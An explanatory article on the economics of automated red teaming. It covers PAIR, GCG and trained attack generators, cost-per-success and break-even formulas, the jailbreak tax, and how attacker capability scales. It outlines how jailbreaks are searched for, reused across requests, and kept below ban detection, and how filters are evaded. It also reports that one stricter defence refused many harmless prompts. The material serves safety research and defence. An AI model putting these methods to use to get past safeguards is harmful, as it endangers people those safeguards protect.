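# The economics of automated red teaming: what it costs to attack and defend AI models

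## Automated red teaming and what an attack consumes

Automated red teaming is the use of software, usually other AI models, to find inputs that make an AI model break its rules. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. Many also add filters that screen what users send and what the model returns. These measures, along with account bans, are called safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who has one can ask new questions without searching for another jailbreak. Each study sets its own threshold for "most". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of seven commercial models by the research organisation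 FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. Somebody plants text in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent that reads it for the user may follow it as an instruction. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of its automated attacker, lists typical aims such as stealing private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory. The paper calls this indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak.

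*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term "red teaming" to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

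### History, 2022 to 2024

Red teaming of language models began largely as manual work. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers, most of them paid $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations, and collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. For *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one DeepMind model write half a million questions for another, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. They also trained the question-writing model to provoke such replies more often. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a search using a model's weights (its internal parameters) could produce attacks that also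 worked on closed commercial systems. Three months later, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that needs no access to weights, only a second language model with suitable instructions. By 2024, there were variants that explore several ways of revising an attack at once.

### One attack, step by step

PAIR's loop is still the standard way to describe automated red teaming. The operator gives the attacker model a goal, and the attacker model writes a prompt to achieve it. The target, which is the model or full system under attack, answers the prompt. A judge then scores the answer to decide whether the attack worked. If the attack succeeded, the loop stops. Otherwise, the prompt, answer and score go back to the attacker model, which writes a new version of the prompt.

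The loop also stops when it reaches a preset limit. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, so the search made at most 90 calls to the target per harmful request. Each call to the target includes only the current prompt. The attacker model processes the whole conversation again each round, so its share of the cost grows with every round.

The cost of an attack depends heavily on the judge that decides whether it has succeeded. If the judge misses a success, the loop keeps running and the operator keeps paying, while a false success ends the search with nothing usable. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority view of three human experts. Because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks, they chose a judge that wrongly flagged 7% of harmless results and missed 47% of real jailbreaks. In 2026, Timm and colleagues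 reported lower error rates with three automated evaluators that had to agree. On 600 human-labelled responses, the false-positive rate was 2.3% and the miss rate was 23.6%. In a small demonstration in *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from the security firm NVISO, the automated grader caught one of two successful attacks and a person reading the results found the other.

A static attack doesn't need the loop, because it is prepared in advance and sent without adjusting to the target's replies. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target or its defences. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks because of cost. They judged that they could afford a live search against each target for a handful of prompts, but not across thousands of attack variants and hundreds of harmful requests.

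### What the loop uses up

An automated attack uses calls to the target model, tokens for the attacker and judge models, computing time, skilled labour and sometimes accounts. Model providers bill by the token, which is a word or a piece of one.

Target calls are the hardest of these to obtain in large numbers. Commercial providers limit how fast a customer may send requests, and repeated hostile prompts can trigger abuse detection, warnings or suspension. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts target calls and attacker calls separately. In its comparison of 11 attack methods, the one that needed the fewest target calls (3.9 per request on average) kept the number low by having its attacker model rewrite prompts repeatedly before sending any. Other methods used less attacker effort and more target calls. A designer can shift effort between the two, but extra attacker tokens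 don't help once the provider has closed the attacker's account.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures an attack by its total arithmetic operations, including the target's passes, any gradient calculations, the attacker model's passes and the judge's. This puts very different attacks on one scale and includes work that a count of calls leaves out. In the paper's experiments, the target wrote roughly 180 to 320 tokens per answer, while the judge read about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens to assess it. In response, He and colleagues object that nobody outside the company can know how much arithmetic a closed model performs, and that two attacks with equal totals may involve very different numbers of calls to the target. Both points seem right. The arithmetic measure suits somebody running every model on their own hardware, while the call count suits somebody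 attacking a hosted service.

Computing time matters even where tokens are cheap. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports runs of 10 to 12 hours with three models working together, and lists this delay as a limitation.

Automation reduces labour but doesn't eliminate it. For the FAR.AI test, two outside specialists rated each of 180 technical requests, and staff labelled the 600 responses used to check the judge. Expertise also reduces the number of calls to the target model. Timm and colleagues compared 1,000 randomly assembled attacks with 500 specified by one experienced red-teamer. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the expert's 500 were universal jailbreaks. On better-defended systems, experts' time becomes the main expense. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time needed to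 find a biological-misuse jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million account bans for January to June 2026. That figure covers every kind of policy violation, so it doesn't measure how many jailbreakers lost access. But it shows that bans are routine, so an attacker planning a long search has to allow for them.

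### Fixed and marginal cost

An attacker pays a fixed cost once, to discover an attack or train a model that produces attacks, and a marginal cost for each further use. A universal jailbreak may take a long search to find, but after that each new harmful request requires little more than a call to the target model and some risk to the account. It needs no attacker model and, if the user can recognise a good answer, no judge. By contrast, PAIR in its basic form needs almost no preparation but runs a new search for every request.

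The longer an attack keeps working, the more uses its fixed cost can be spread over. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. A patch can therefore stop a particular prompt from working but leave much of the knowledge behind it usable, so the next version costs less to find than the first.

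### Three families of method

Attacks that search using the model's weights take the most computation per attempt. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from Zou and colleagues. It adds a string of tokens to a request and improves the string step by step, using the model's gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input would alter the output) to pick promising substitutions and then testing a batch of them. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, GCG used around 256,000 queries per harmful request, while PAIR averaged between 10 and 56 per success, depending on the target. The two numbers measure different things because GCG's queries run on the attacker's own copy of the model, where no provider can limit or watch them. Those queries still take computing time. On one graphics processor, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours for a GCG run over 200 requests,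 and half an hour to an hour for PAIR or for fixed templates.

Outsiders can search this way only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Attacks found on open models can transfer to closed ones, but they do so erratically. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1% on Claude. Chao and colleagues measured 4% on a later version of GPT-4, using a different set-up.

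In the second family, a prompted attacker model does the searching, as in PAIR. The fixed cost is small because the attack needs only some instructions and a model willing to follow them. Safety-trained models tend to refuse the job, but this is a minor obstacle. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models before using them as attackers. After this setup, nearly all the spending is marginal and goes to target calls and tokens.

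The third family consists of red-team generators, which are models trained specifically to produce attacks. Most of the spending comes upfront, in training. Perez and colleagues rewarded their question-writing model for eliciting harmful replies and raised the share of questions that drew an offensive answer from 3.7% to over 40%. But the model relied mostly on one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. Wallace and colleagues tried to prevent such narrowing by training GPT-Red against a varied population of defending models that were learning at the same time. This took computing on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. Training can also be done on a much smaller scale. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter generator that accepts new goals in plain language.

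A trained generator still uses calls to the target model. GPT-Red tests its drafts on the defending model and revises them, and it tends to do this more often than GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model in the same role. Training makes the generator more successful for the same number of calls. The generator can also be reused against other models, and GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

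All three families have to outperform some very cheap attacks. He and colleagues found that eight hand-written templates succeeded on 90.7% of harmful requests, averaged over five target models, and that randomly varying a prompt reached 81.3% within 100 target calls. Neither method used an attacker model, and most methods that did scored lower. However, the targets were mostly small or older models, and Timm and colleagues note that static attacks tend to level off against the most robust systems. An expensive search might be worth its cost against those systems.

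### Who pays

A malicious attacker needs only one usable answer and can stop once they have it. If one company's model resists the attack, another company's may not, and the attacker is free to try it. However, the attacker pays the public price for calls to the target model and bears the full risk of being banned.

The developer runs the target on its own machines, can use the weights, and does not risk being banned. But it needs many different attacks for adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks by training on them. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's predecessors in training each production model since GPT-5.2, which spreads a large fixed cost over several releases.

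Outside evaluators are in the most difficult position because they generally pay for access as customers do, yet have to support a general claim about a model. A search that finds no successful attack also always uses the whole budget. Running all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attack variants on all 360 harmful requests against four models would have taken more than two million trials, so the team screened the variants on small samples first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) addresses the same problem by choosing the order in which to try attacks. With a library of 30 attacks, simply trying those with the best past record first broke GPT-5.2 on 77% of requests within five attempts.

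Evaluators may also lose their accounts for testing models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, which in effect threatens independent testers with bans or legal action. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, forbids such testing without prior approval in its *Red Teaming* policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspension. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects security researchers with firms, launched a framework of this kind, according to SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026). Such protection is one of the few measures that lower evaluators' costs without also lowering attackers' costs.

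The loop needs a goal, a target and some tokens, and it works the same way whether a criminal, a developer or an evaluator runs it. It replaces patient, inventive human effort, which was scarce for all three, and once researchers publish a method, nobody else has to invent it. Across more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker model's average success rose almost linearly with its general ability, so each stronger open-weight release gives all three groups a better attacker that they don't have to train. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker, so anyone who keeps using the same attacker model can expect it to succeed less often as targets improve.

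## Defining the cost of an attack and when an attack pays

Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder added work factor to their design principles for secure computers, but warned that it carried over only imperfectly from physical security. They also pointed out that security is a negative requirement, because designers can prove a system secure only by showing that they have anticipated every possible threat. Nobody can do that for a language model, so it makes sense to ask how much it costs to break one.

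Jailbreak research usually reports an attack success rate rather than a cost, often the share of harmful requests on which an attack works within a fixed number of tries. Ehghaghi and colleagues illustrate the problem with this measure using two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, both models have a success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort. Counting total computation, as Ehghaghi and colleagues do, would show the difference, but a simpler calculation needs only two averages.

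### Cost per success

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, present a defence that trains a model to check the whole conversation for signs of manipulation before each reply. To evaluate it, they work out what an attacker spends per successful jailbreak. Suppose the attacker tries N requests, spends an average of b on each, and succeeds on a share p of them. The total spend is N × b and the number of successes is N × p. Dividing one by the other removes N:

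cost per success = b ÷ p

The cost of an attack includes the money spent on every failed attempt. Password researchers use similar reasoning when they rate a password by the expected number of guesses needed to find it.

In a hypothetical example, an attack on an undefended model costs $2 per request on average and succeeds on 80% of requests, so each success costs $2.50. After the developer adds a defence, the attacker searches for longer, spending an average of $5 per request, and succeeds on only 10%, so each success costs $50. The ratio of defended to undefended cost per success is 20, because the success rate fell eightfold and the longer search raised spending per request 2.5-fold.

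Miah and colleagues call this ratio the Defense Robustness Index. They ran seven attacks, each spreading a harmful request over several messages, against Llama-3.1-8B (a small open-weight model) with and without their defence. The ratio ranged from 3.1 to 122. For one attack, Chain-of-Attacks, the success rate fell from 98.3% to 21.7%, a factor of 4.5, but the cost per success rose 11.5-fold because each search also ran about two and a half times as long. For another, Crescendo, the success rate fell and the cost per success rose by the same factor, 5.2, so the change in success rate alone would have shown how much the cost rose.

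The largest ratios are also the least certain, because they are calculated from very few successes. The figure of 122 comes from an attack called ICON, which succeeded on two of 120 requests (1.7%). With the same spending, one more success would have lowered the ratio to about 81, and one fewer would have raised it to about 244. With no successes, the ratio would have no finite value.

The ratio also assumes that the attacker keeps using the same attack. An attacker who finds that ICON no longer works will switch to whatever is now cheapest, so a defence is worth only what it adds to the cost of the cheapest attack. The TRACE results don't give that cost, because Miah and colleagues count effort in conversation turns for some attacks and in attempts or search rounds for others. The units cancel within each ratio, but costs in different units can't be compared across attacks.

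The average can also mislead an attacker who wants one particular answer. Suppose half of all requests succeed after the attacker spends $1, and the other half still fail after $9. The average spend is $5 per request and the success rate is 50%, so the cost per success is $10. But an attacker who needs an answer from the difficult half may not get it, however much they spend.

### Reusable attacks

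Dividing spend by success rate treats every success as a new purchase, which is wrong for an attack that someone can find once and use repeatedly. If the fixed cost of finding it is F, the marginal cost of each use is m and the attacker uses it n times, then:

cost per use = F ÷ n + m

In the same example, a fresh search against the defended model costs $50 per success. Suppose a universal jailbreak for that model costs $5,000 to find and 50 cents per use. Its average cost is $5,000.50 for a single use, $50.50 per use over 100 uses, and $1 per use over 10,000. It becomes cheaper than fresh searches at the 102nd use. If the provider patches it after 20 uses, each use has cost $250.50. If the jailbreak works on only 80% of requests, the marginal cost per success rises to 62.5 cents, because failed uses also cost 50 cents each.

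A developer who tested only fresh searches would therefore report a price of $50 while a heavy user of a universal jailbreak was paying about $1. This is why Timm and colleagues estimate the fixed cost directly, as the expected spend in dollars before an attacker finds a universal jailbreak for a given model. The estimate depends on how many candidate jailbreaks work and how different they are, since ten that rely on the same idea leave a model less exposed than ten that exploit separate weaknesses. It also depends on the attacker's method, so they give one estimate for an attacker who screens each candidate on a small sample and another for one who always pays for the full test.

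*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* makes a similar distinction for ordinary cybercrime, between scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, and targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to find victims worth much more than average. Likewise, searching for a new jailbreak for every request is worthwhile only when the answers are valuable, while a universal jailbreak can make low-value requests worthwhile too.

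But attacks that reach millions of people are hard to hide, so they alert defenders and attract competitors, according to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Using a universal jailbreak heavily spreads its fixed cost over more attacks but probably also gets it patched sooner. Someone with an expensive jailbreak therefore has a reason to use it sparingly, even though each use costs almost nothing.

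### The break-even condition

An attack pays when the chance of success (p) times the value of one successful output (V) exceeds the cost of trying (b), or p × V > b. Dividing both sides by p gives V > b ÷ p, so the output has to be worth more than the cost per success. In the example, a fresh search pays only for answers worth more than $50.

A reusable attack is profitable when the total value of its uses exceeds the fixed cost plus the cost of each use: n × V > F + n × m. If each answer is worth $20, the universal jailbreak becomes profitable at the 257th use. Between 102 and 256 uses, it is cheaper than fresh searches but still loses money.

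*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* applies the same condition to financially motivated criminals and argues that people usually leave out some of the costs, such as finding suitable victims and turning access into money. The gain must also be an average over all attacks, including failures. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. This might open an occasional account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

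Turning access into money can be the hardest part of an attack. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password also needs someone to receive the money and send it on irreversibly. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the supply of such people limits the trade more than the supply of passwords does. A jailbroken answer is also only one input to a crime. A fraudulent email earns nothing until someone sends it, a victim believes it and the money moves. If one of these later steps is the bottleneck, a cheaper jailbreak won't add much harm.

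Cheaper attacks can also make small targets worthwhile. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a simple model by Carlini and colleagues (2025). In this model, the value of an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. When language models reduce that cost, criminals can profit from attacking niche programs that previously had too few users to be worth the work.

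### Are jailbroken answers worth having?

The value of an answer depends on its quality, which a jailbreak can reduce. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss. It is difficult to grade harmful answers because that takes expertise, and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. The researchers therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology, and reworded mathematics problems in alarming terms so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would reject them. Then they applied eight types of jailbreak and marked the answers. They define the tax as:

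jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy counts only questions that the model answered, which keeps the quality of the answers separate from the success rate.

The tax varied widely. PAIR removed 91% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics. Many-shot jailbreaking, which uses very long prompts, reduced accuracy very little but succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. An attack's success rate had no clear relation to its tax, and larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest accuracy loss from any attack was 26%.

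If value is proportional to accuracy, a 90% tax reduces the value of a $20 answer to $2. The universal jailbreak in the example would then need 3,334 uses to break even instead of 257. In practice, value is unlikely to be proportional to accuracy, because one wrong step can ruin a long procedure, and an attacker who can't recognise the mistake has to pay somebody to check the answer or risk acting on a wrong one.

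A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the tax was much smaller on stronger models. The Anthropic team tested 28 jailbreaks on five biology benchmarks and, as a determined attacker would, kept each jailbreak's best score from ten ways of asking the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. One reason was that many jailbreaks disguised the request, and weaker models often failed to decode it.

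The most effective jailbreak in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, is an automated search for text that gets a request past a developer's filters. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On 25 harmful biology requests, it evaded Anthropic's filters 92–100% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues found that versions better at evading the filter did not do more damage to the answers.

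The two papers' findings conflict less than their headline results suggest. The largest losses in 2025 came from PAIR and a related method, both of which use a second model to rewrite the request. The 28 jailbreaks in the later paper are fixed transformations that need no second model, so they don't show whether the losses from PAIR have also shrunk. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, used harmless questions as stand-ins for harmful ones, and note that most of their jailbreaks don't get past current filters. Losses were also higher on tasks that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the benchmark that needed the most and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, in which a model carries out a series of actions, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

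Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the tax in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. This seems right for question answering, because an attacker will choose the jailbreak that gets past the safeguards and degrades the model least, so an average over 28 jailbreaks understates the threat. There is less evidence for long agentic tasks, where the tax may still offer some protection.

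### Choosing the cheapest model

An attacker who can choose among models needs to pay only for the cheapest jailbreak. Suppose three models can all answer a harmful question well enough, and a working jailbreak costs $5,000 for the first, $800 for the second and $40 for the third. The attacker pays $40, and still pays $40 if the first developer raises the cost of jailbreaking its model to $50,000. If the third developer raises the cost for its model to $2,000, the attacker switches to the second model and pays $800. A developer can therefore raise the cost of misuse only if its model is the cheapest to jailbreak, and then only up to the cost of jailbreaking the next cheapest.

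This argument depends on the models being interchangeable. If only the most expensive model can do the job, its price is what matters. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks, which gives attackers a reason to pay more for a strong model. Attackers also have to know which model is cheapest, which may depend on the type of harm.

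In most prompt injection, the attacker can't switch to a weaker model. Someone who plants instructions in a web page to steal a company's data has to defeat whichever AI agent that company uses, so a developer that makes its agent more resistant protects its own customers directly. Much of the effort spent on resisting jailbreaks, by contrast, may only send the attacker to a competitor's model.

### How much should a defender spend?

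The standard economic model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains it without much mathematics. A firm has an asset and would lose L if it were breached. The probability of a breach is v, so the expected loss is v × L. Spending z on security lowers that probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until the next dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss.

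Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of functions linking security spending to risk, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. If the expected loss is $10 million, a firm should spend at most $3.7 million. Other researchers extended the rule to more functions, and some found exceptions. Under one relaxed assumption, the required investment can reach 100% of the expected loss.

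The model also implies that the most vulnerable asset shouldn't always get the most money. In the paper's worked example, a breach of any one of a firm's databases would cost it $100 million. The firm spends $4 million on a database with a 60% chance of a breach but only $3 million on one with an 80% chance. The example assumes that security spending reduces risk faster for the more vulnerable database, so the first few million dollars remove nearly all of its risk. A developer could likewise spend its next million dollars on the type of misuse where it would prevent the most harm, which may not be where jailbreaks are most common.

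Parts of the model fit AI poorly. It treats the threat as fixed, but attackers respond to prices and may switch to another AI model. It also needs an estimate of the loss, and nobody has a reliable one for rare catastrophes. Finally, safeguards can harm ordinary service, and that harm counts as part of a developer's spending. Miah and colleagues trained a stricter version of their defence that cut the success rates of two attacks to 0.8% and 3.3%, compared with about 21% for the main version. But the stricter version refused 36.7% of a set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, while the main version refused 7.0%.

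A larger difficulty is that most victims of misuse are neither the developer nor its customers. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that security tends to fail when the party able to protect a system doesn't bear the loss. His main example was cash-machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, although they spent more on security.

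A later extension of the Gordon–Loeb model adds the losses that fall on others. If misuse of an AI model has an expected cost of $10 million to its developer and $90 million to everyone else, the limit on worthwhile spending is $3.7 million counting only the developer's losses and $37 million counting everyone's. But by the lowest-price argument, spending by one developer may only move the misuse to other models. Society gets the full benefit only if the developers of the other cheap models also improve their safeguards, and none of them has a strong commercial reason to pay for that. Anderson thought such problems needed regulation more than better technology.

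### Where the theory fails

The break-even condition works best for criminals who want money. Larry Loeb (2016) reported on a survey in which 69% of attackers said money was their motive, so profit may not matter to a large minority. Someone who wants to kill people or embarrass a government may value success so highly that almost any cost is worth it to them. They still have to be able to afford the attack, and a $50,000 jailbreak that is within a state's budget would stop a fanatic with $5,000. For these attackers, the original idea of a work factor is more useful than a profit calculation, because what matters is how the cost compares with their resources.

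Many attackers don't put a price on their own time either. Anderson imagines Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and has a day job, so he can spend only 1,000 hours a year looking for flaws in a large program. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, has 10 million hours of testing. The program has a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy should find about one bug a year. Anderson says that Brian finds 100,000 and has a 10% chance of finding Paddy's, but his assumptions give 10,000 and 1%. The correction strengthens his point that Brian will probably miss the bug Paddy finds, even with 10,000 times as much testing.

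If a model's weaknesses are independent, a developer that finds thousands of them can still lose to a hobbyist who finds one more. Anderson mentions some ways to avoid this, including a single fix that removes many bugs at once. Similarly, if ten jailbreaks rely on one idea, a defence against that idea would stop all ten.

An attack might cost a hobbyist only the price of a few tokens, while hiring a specialist for the same hours would cost thousands of dollars. Both are valid measures, one of what the attacker spends and the other of what the skill costs to hire. In the 2016 survey, attackers earned an average of $28,744 a year for 705 hours of work, or about $41 an hour, and 60% said they would give up on a target after 40 more hours. At that rate, roughly $1,600 of extra labour would deter most of them. The survey is old and covered ordinary hacking, much of which AI can now do, so the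 dollar figure is only of historical interest. But the survey does suggest that delay can deter people even when their time costs them no money.

The formulas also leave out the risk of getting caught. Suppose each call to a hosted model has an independent 1% chance of triggering a ban. A search of 90 calls then has a 60% chance of triggering one, while a single use of a known jailbreak has a 1% chance. If a new account costs $20, this adds about $12 to the expected cost of the search and 20 cents to that of the single use. If detection could lead to prison, that risk might outweigh every other cost, even at the same probabilities.

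Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, try to account for the risk of detection by giving less credit to successes that took more calls. Their penalty rises with the square of the share of the call budget used, up to 20%. It lowered PAIR's score against one small model from 60% to 48%. PAIR used its whole budget in their experiments, so every success lost the maximum 20%, a figure the researchers chose. They applied the same penalty to GCG, even though its search can run out of the provider's sight. Menon and Cheng say that the effectiveness of real detection systems still needs testing. Until someone measures it, the penalty can't be converted into a price.

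## Controlled experiments on attacker strength and compute

An attacker's cost per success depends on the attacker model, the target and the number of attempts the attacker can afford. Researchers can change one of these and hold the others fixed. They mostly use open-weight models on their own machines, where nobody can ban them, so their results leave out the risk of detection.

### The capability gap

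Panfilov and colleagues ran the largest study of attacker strength, testing 22 attacker models against 29 targets. An earlier version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 pairings. For each pair, the researchers ran four attack methods in which a language model imitates a human red-teamer, with about 25 tries per harmful request. They spent about $2,000 on API calls.

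They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers academic subjects. To compare an attacker with a target, they turned each exam score into odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and took the difference of the logarithms:

capability gap = ln(attacker's odds) − ln(target's odds)

An attacker that scores 80% has odds of 4, and a target that scores 90% has odds of 9, so the gap in log-odds is −0.81. On this logarithmic scale, a rise from 97% to 98% counts for slightly more than a rise from 50% to 60%.

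For a given target, the log-odds of a successful attack rise roughly linearly with the attacker's strength relative to the target's. The success rate therefore follows an S-shaped curve. It is low when the attacker is much weaker than the target, climbs steeply when the two models are close, and levels off once the attacker is much stronger.

Each target has its own curve, and some of the early Llama models don't fit the general pattern. They resisted attackers that, judging by exam scores, should have beaten them easily. General ability therefore isn't the only thing that makes a model hard to attack, and safety training can probably protect a weak model too.

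Attack success also correlated with scores on the exam's social-science questions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that developers should therefore measure how persuasive their models are. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a model that does well on one part of the exam usually does well on the rest.

The curve also predicts that people who attack models by hand will succeed less and less often as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues treated a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%. A target that scores 90% is then about level with the human, and one that scores 95% is ahead by 0.77 in log-odds, nearly the gap between models scoring 80% and 90%.

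An academic exam probably doesn't measure what human red-teamers are good at. The specialist whose attacks did much better than random ones in the FAR.AI test had experience with jailbreaks, which the exam doesn't cover. The UK AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold rise in the time needed to find a jailbreak, which fits the forecast, but better filters could explain it just as well. People also use AI tools, so their ability as attackers isn't really fixed.

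### When attacker and target both improve

Since the curve depends on the difference between two models, progress on both sides can cancel out. Take a hypothetical target that an equally capable attacker breaks half the time, and suppose that each unit of the gap changes the log-odds of success by 2. The attacker spends $2 per request. Dividing the spend by the success rate gives:

cost per success = $2 × (1 + e^(−2 × gap))

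If the attacker and target models both score 70% on the exam, a successful attack costs $4. If the target improves to 85% and the attacker model stays the same, the success rate falls to 14.5% and the cost rises to about $13.80. If the target improves to 95%, the cost rises to about $135, but it returns to $4 if the attacker switches to a model that also scores 95%.

The cost grows exponentially as the target gets stronger relative to the attacker. However weak the target, the cost can't fall below $2, because even an attacker that always succeeds has to pay for the attempt. The formula somewhat understates the cost against strong targets because failed searches use their whole budget, which raises the average spend.

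A stronger attacker model may also cost more to run, and success rates don't include that cost. In the example, if the model able to match the 85% target raises spending from $2 to $6 per request, each success costs $12, only $1.80 less than before the upgrade.

Attackers and defenders also improve at different times. A deployed model stays the same until its developer updates or replaces it, and in the meantime every stronger open-weight release makes it cheaper to attack. For the newest closed models, the cost of an attack depends on how far the best open-weight attackers trail behind them. If that gap stays constant on the log-odds scale, so does the success rate, and the cost of a successful attack follows the price of computing. If the gap grows, attacks get more expensive.

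We can't determine from MMLU-Pro scores which of these is happening, because near the top of the exam a few badly written questions can move the log-odds as much as a real difference in ability. An attacker also can't use a curve fitted at 25 tries per request to estimate how much the 1,000th try would help.

### Counting operations

To compare methods whose tries differ in cost, Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations. A language model's pass over a piece of text takes roughly:

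operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

A target with 7 billion parameters (7B) uses 3.5 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer. An attack that picks from fixed templates needs little more compute than it takes to generate and judge this answer. PAIR also runs an attacker model. GCG, the gradient search, adds far more compute because each step calculates gradients and tests 128 candidate changes. Ehghaghi and colleagues count each step as 131 passes over about 100 tokens, or roughly 183 trillion operations for the 7B target.

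Each attack ran for up to ten steps on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the experiment was repeated with ten random seeds. A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken after each number of steps against the average operations per request up to that step. The curve's main summary is compute to 50% risk, the average operations per request when the attack has broken half of the requests. That average includes the requests the attack failed to break, so the compute per success is about twice as high.

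The table shows compute to 50% risk in trillions of operations. The figures in brackets are the share of requests broken after ten steps. Qwen is Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and Tulu 3 is a family whose developers released a version from each training stage.

| Target | Gradient search (GCG) | Attacker model (PAIR) | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
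| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
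| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

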